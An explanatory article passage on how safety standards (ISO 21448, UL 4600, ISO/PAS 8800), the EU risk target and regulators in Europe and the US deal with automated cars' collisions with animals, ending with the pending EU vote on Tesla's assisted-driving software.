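The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part of the car has failed. It sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. The table gives an animal example for each of the four combinations.

| | The car handles it safely | The car is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | A large dog crosses a city street in daylight, and the car stops as it did in tests | A moose stands on an unlit road, and tests have shown that the car detects it too late from 100 km/h |
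| Unknown to the developer | An escaped llama blocks the lane, and the car stops because its lidar detects something solid | A kangaroo hops in front of a car whose developer has only considered moose |

Engineers first look for weaknesses in the design and for the conditions that expose them, known in the standard as triggering conditions. In the kangaroo's case, the weakness is the assumption that every object touches the road, and the triggering condition is the hop. Once engineers know about a danger, they can improve the software or restrict where the car drives. They have to search for unknown dangers, for example by driving in new regions or varying simulated scenarios at random. They can never be sure they have found every danger, so the developer must also argue that the residual risk, which remains after all design measures and tests, is acceptable.

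"Unknown" here means unknown to the developer. Engineers may not know how kangaroos move, for example, though any farmer near Canberra does. A hazard the engineers did not know about can therefore still be reasonably foreseeable in law, which weakens the manufacturer's position after a crash.

The standard counts only harm to people. If nobody in the car or behind it was in danger, the standard would class both Avride's collision with the duck and the collision that killed the cat KitKat as "safe". But software that loses track of a cat under the bumper could also lose track of a child. A developer should therefore classify the fault by the worst harm it could cause, whatever the car hit.

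### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020. Philip Koopman led the drafting. Much of it consists of long lists of topics, and the safety case must address each one or explain why it does not apply. The standard prescribes no road tests or pass marks. For perception, the developer must argue that the label set covers the ODD well enough, and consider what happens when an object fits none of the labels. These lists are incomplete too, so the standard also requires the developer to look for surprises after release.

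It does this partly through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, the safety case might claim that the car detects any animal taller than 30 cm at 50 metres in the dark. The indicator could be the share of such animals that the car first detects at less than 50 metres. If the share rises above the level in the safety case, the argument has failed and needs repair. This suits rare animals, because the developer doesn't have to wait for a collision to find the problem.

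ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, with particular attention to training data. Developers following it derive requirements for a dataset from what the system must do safely, analyse the data for gaps, check the labels, and keep the dataset up to date after release. They would have to consider what happens when annotators leave deer unlabelled and the network learns to treat them as background, and to justify a dataset that shows deer only from the side and in daylight. The document does not specify how many pictures of deer would be enough.

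Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. An authority could still use them to judge a safety case, for example by asking why the manufacturer omitted a topic that UL 4600 covers.

### One death in ten million hours

The EU regulation on EUR-Lex gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for introducing an automated driving system. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable. US roads had 39,254 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles. Assuming an average speed of 30 mph, that is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so the EU target is just over a quarter of the US rate.

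Crashes involving animals add little to this total. The AAA study's 277 deaths a year amount to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or less than 3 per cent of the target. An ADS ten times as dangerous as human drivers around animals would account for 26 per cent of the target, and could still meet the target if it was safe enough in all other situations.

The target is an even weaker test of how a car handles a single species. Suppose a car meets one camel every million hours, hits every one, and one collision in 50 kills a person. Camels then add 10⁻⁶ × 1/50, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, deaths per hour. This is a fifth of the target, so the car may still pass. The target counts only human deaths, so even if the car runs over every cat it meets, the cats' deaths don't count towards it.

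Even the overall figure is hard to verify. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour takes 30 million hours without a death. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would be about 14 million hours at an average of 20 mph. Showing that camels alone account for less than a hundredth of the target would take 3 billion hours.

The Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, avoids some of this averaging in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) by defining risk so that either the likelihood of a hazard or its consequence can make the risk unacceptable. An authority that followed this principle could refuse a car that hits every camel, however good its average, but it would still have to decide which consequences are bad enough to justify refusal.

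### What an authority can demand

Restricting the ODD works best when the danger depends on place or time, because it doesn't require better software. Tesla did this voluntarily in Austin by ending service before midnight. But the car must be able to check the restriction in advance, using a map, the clock, the height of the sun or a weather report. An authority should reject a condition such as "no large animals on the road", because the car would detect that it was outside its ODD only when a moose appeared.

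Driving more slowly helps with almost any animal, including those not on a list. An authority could require, as a condition of approval, the speed limit suggested earlier, which lets the car stop within its reliable detection distance. The limit would have to allow for the time the software takes to decide. If the detection distance is 50 metres, the limit is 83 km/h for a car that reacts at once, but 65 km/h if the software needs another second to confirm the animal. On a fast road, other drivers would overtake such a slow car, some of them dangerously, so the limit makes most sense on particular stretches at particular hours.

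A second type of sensor would help most with animals that cameras miss in the dark. The UN group working on the rules must keep them technology-neutral, so it is unlikely to require lidar. A bill in New Jersey would require two kinds of sensor beyond cameras, according to Popa. Such a rule is easy to check, but a car with lidar could still have software that ignores small objects. In principle, it would be better to require a minimum detection rate for small, dark objects at night and let the manufacturer choose the sensors. Until an authority has a convincing test for this, requiring a second sensor is a reasonable substitute.

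An authority could also require a run-time monitor, which is software that flags unfamiliar objects while the car is driving. Most of its alarms would probably be false, so the car should respond by easing off the accelerator rather than braking hard. The authority should ask for the monitor's results by object size and light level, and should ask whether the monitor relies on the same cameras as the rest of the system.

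Near-miss reports can reveal hazards that nobody listed. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested possible warning measures on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Headway does not measure the distance to an animal, and neither measure can register a duck that the software has not detected, so manufacturers would also have to search their recordings for missed animals.

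The reports arrive only once the cars are on the road, so there is reason to combine them with a restricted ODD at first. An authority could allow a service in daylight and extend it to dusk after, for example, 300 independent dusk encounters with deer under a safety driver and no failure. By the rule of three, it could then be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for deer in those conditions was below 1 per cent. For rarer animals, the authority would have to rely more on lower speed and generic obstacle detection.

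Checking any of this is harder when a single network does all the driving, from camera image to steering. In October, Japan told the UN group that such end-to-end systems offer little insight into their decisions and make it hard to find the cause of an accident. There may be no set of object labels for an authority to inspect, and no record that the software mistook a deer for a bicycle. The group has put these systems on the agenda for its next phase, which begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

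### The American approach

The United States has no federal standard for an ADS, so manufacturers have no specific requirements to certify their systems against. Sidley explains that federal law requires standards to be specific and objective, which fits poorly with a safety case that each manufacturer argues in its own way. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft GTR, including on conflicts with US standards (NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the GTR into its regulations, though the GTR may influence what American regulators expect. China, by contrast, has based national rules on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

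NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, behaviour after a crash and data monitoring among the possible chapters, and the comment period runs until July 2027. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would expand the agency's authority and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework.

In practice, NHTSA acts mostly after something has gone wrong, by requiring crash reports, opening investigations and ordering recalls. None of this depends on a list of hazards, so the agency could investigate Avride for failing to avoid objects in the road without having a rule about ducks. The public also learned details of the duck's death from a federal crash report, whereas the death would not have counted as a critical occurrence under the EU criteria. The American system is better at revealing collisions with small animals, but it requires much less evidence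 before the first driverless trip.

### The EU vote on Tesla's driver assistance

EU countries did not vote on Tesla's driver assistance software on 6 October 2026, although Popa had reported early that month, shortly after Musk's remark about grey kittens, that they would. Loupia had reported in September, in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026), that the committee would spend only 25 minutes on further discussion. The next opportunity to vote is a meeting on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

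Tesla has renamed its Full Self-Driving software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe because regulators objected to the original name. The Netherlands approved it provisionally in April and then requested approval for the whole EU (Faisal (2026), in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15*). EU approval requires the support of 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing 65 per cent of the population. By late November, 12 states supported it (Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). Germany's transport minister also backs fast approval (Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*).

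The vote covers software that needs a supervising driver, not driverless cars. The driver remains liable and has to brake if the software fails to detect a deer. The software uses the same cameras as the robotaxis in Austin, so weaknesses at night may affect both. A driver may also fail to notice a grey kitten on grey tarmac. To run robotaxis in Europe, Tesla would need a separate approval for an automated driving system (ADS), with a safety case that does not rely on a driver.
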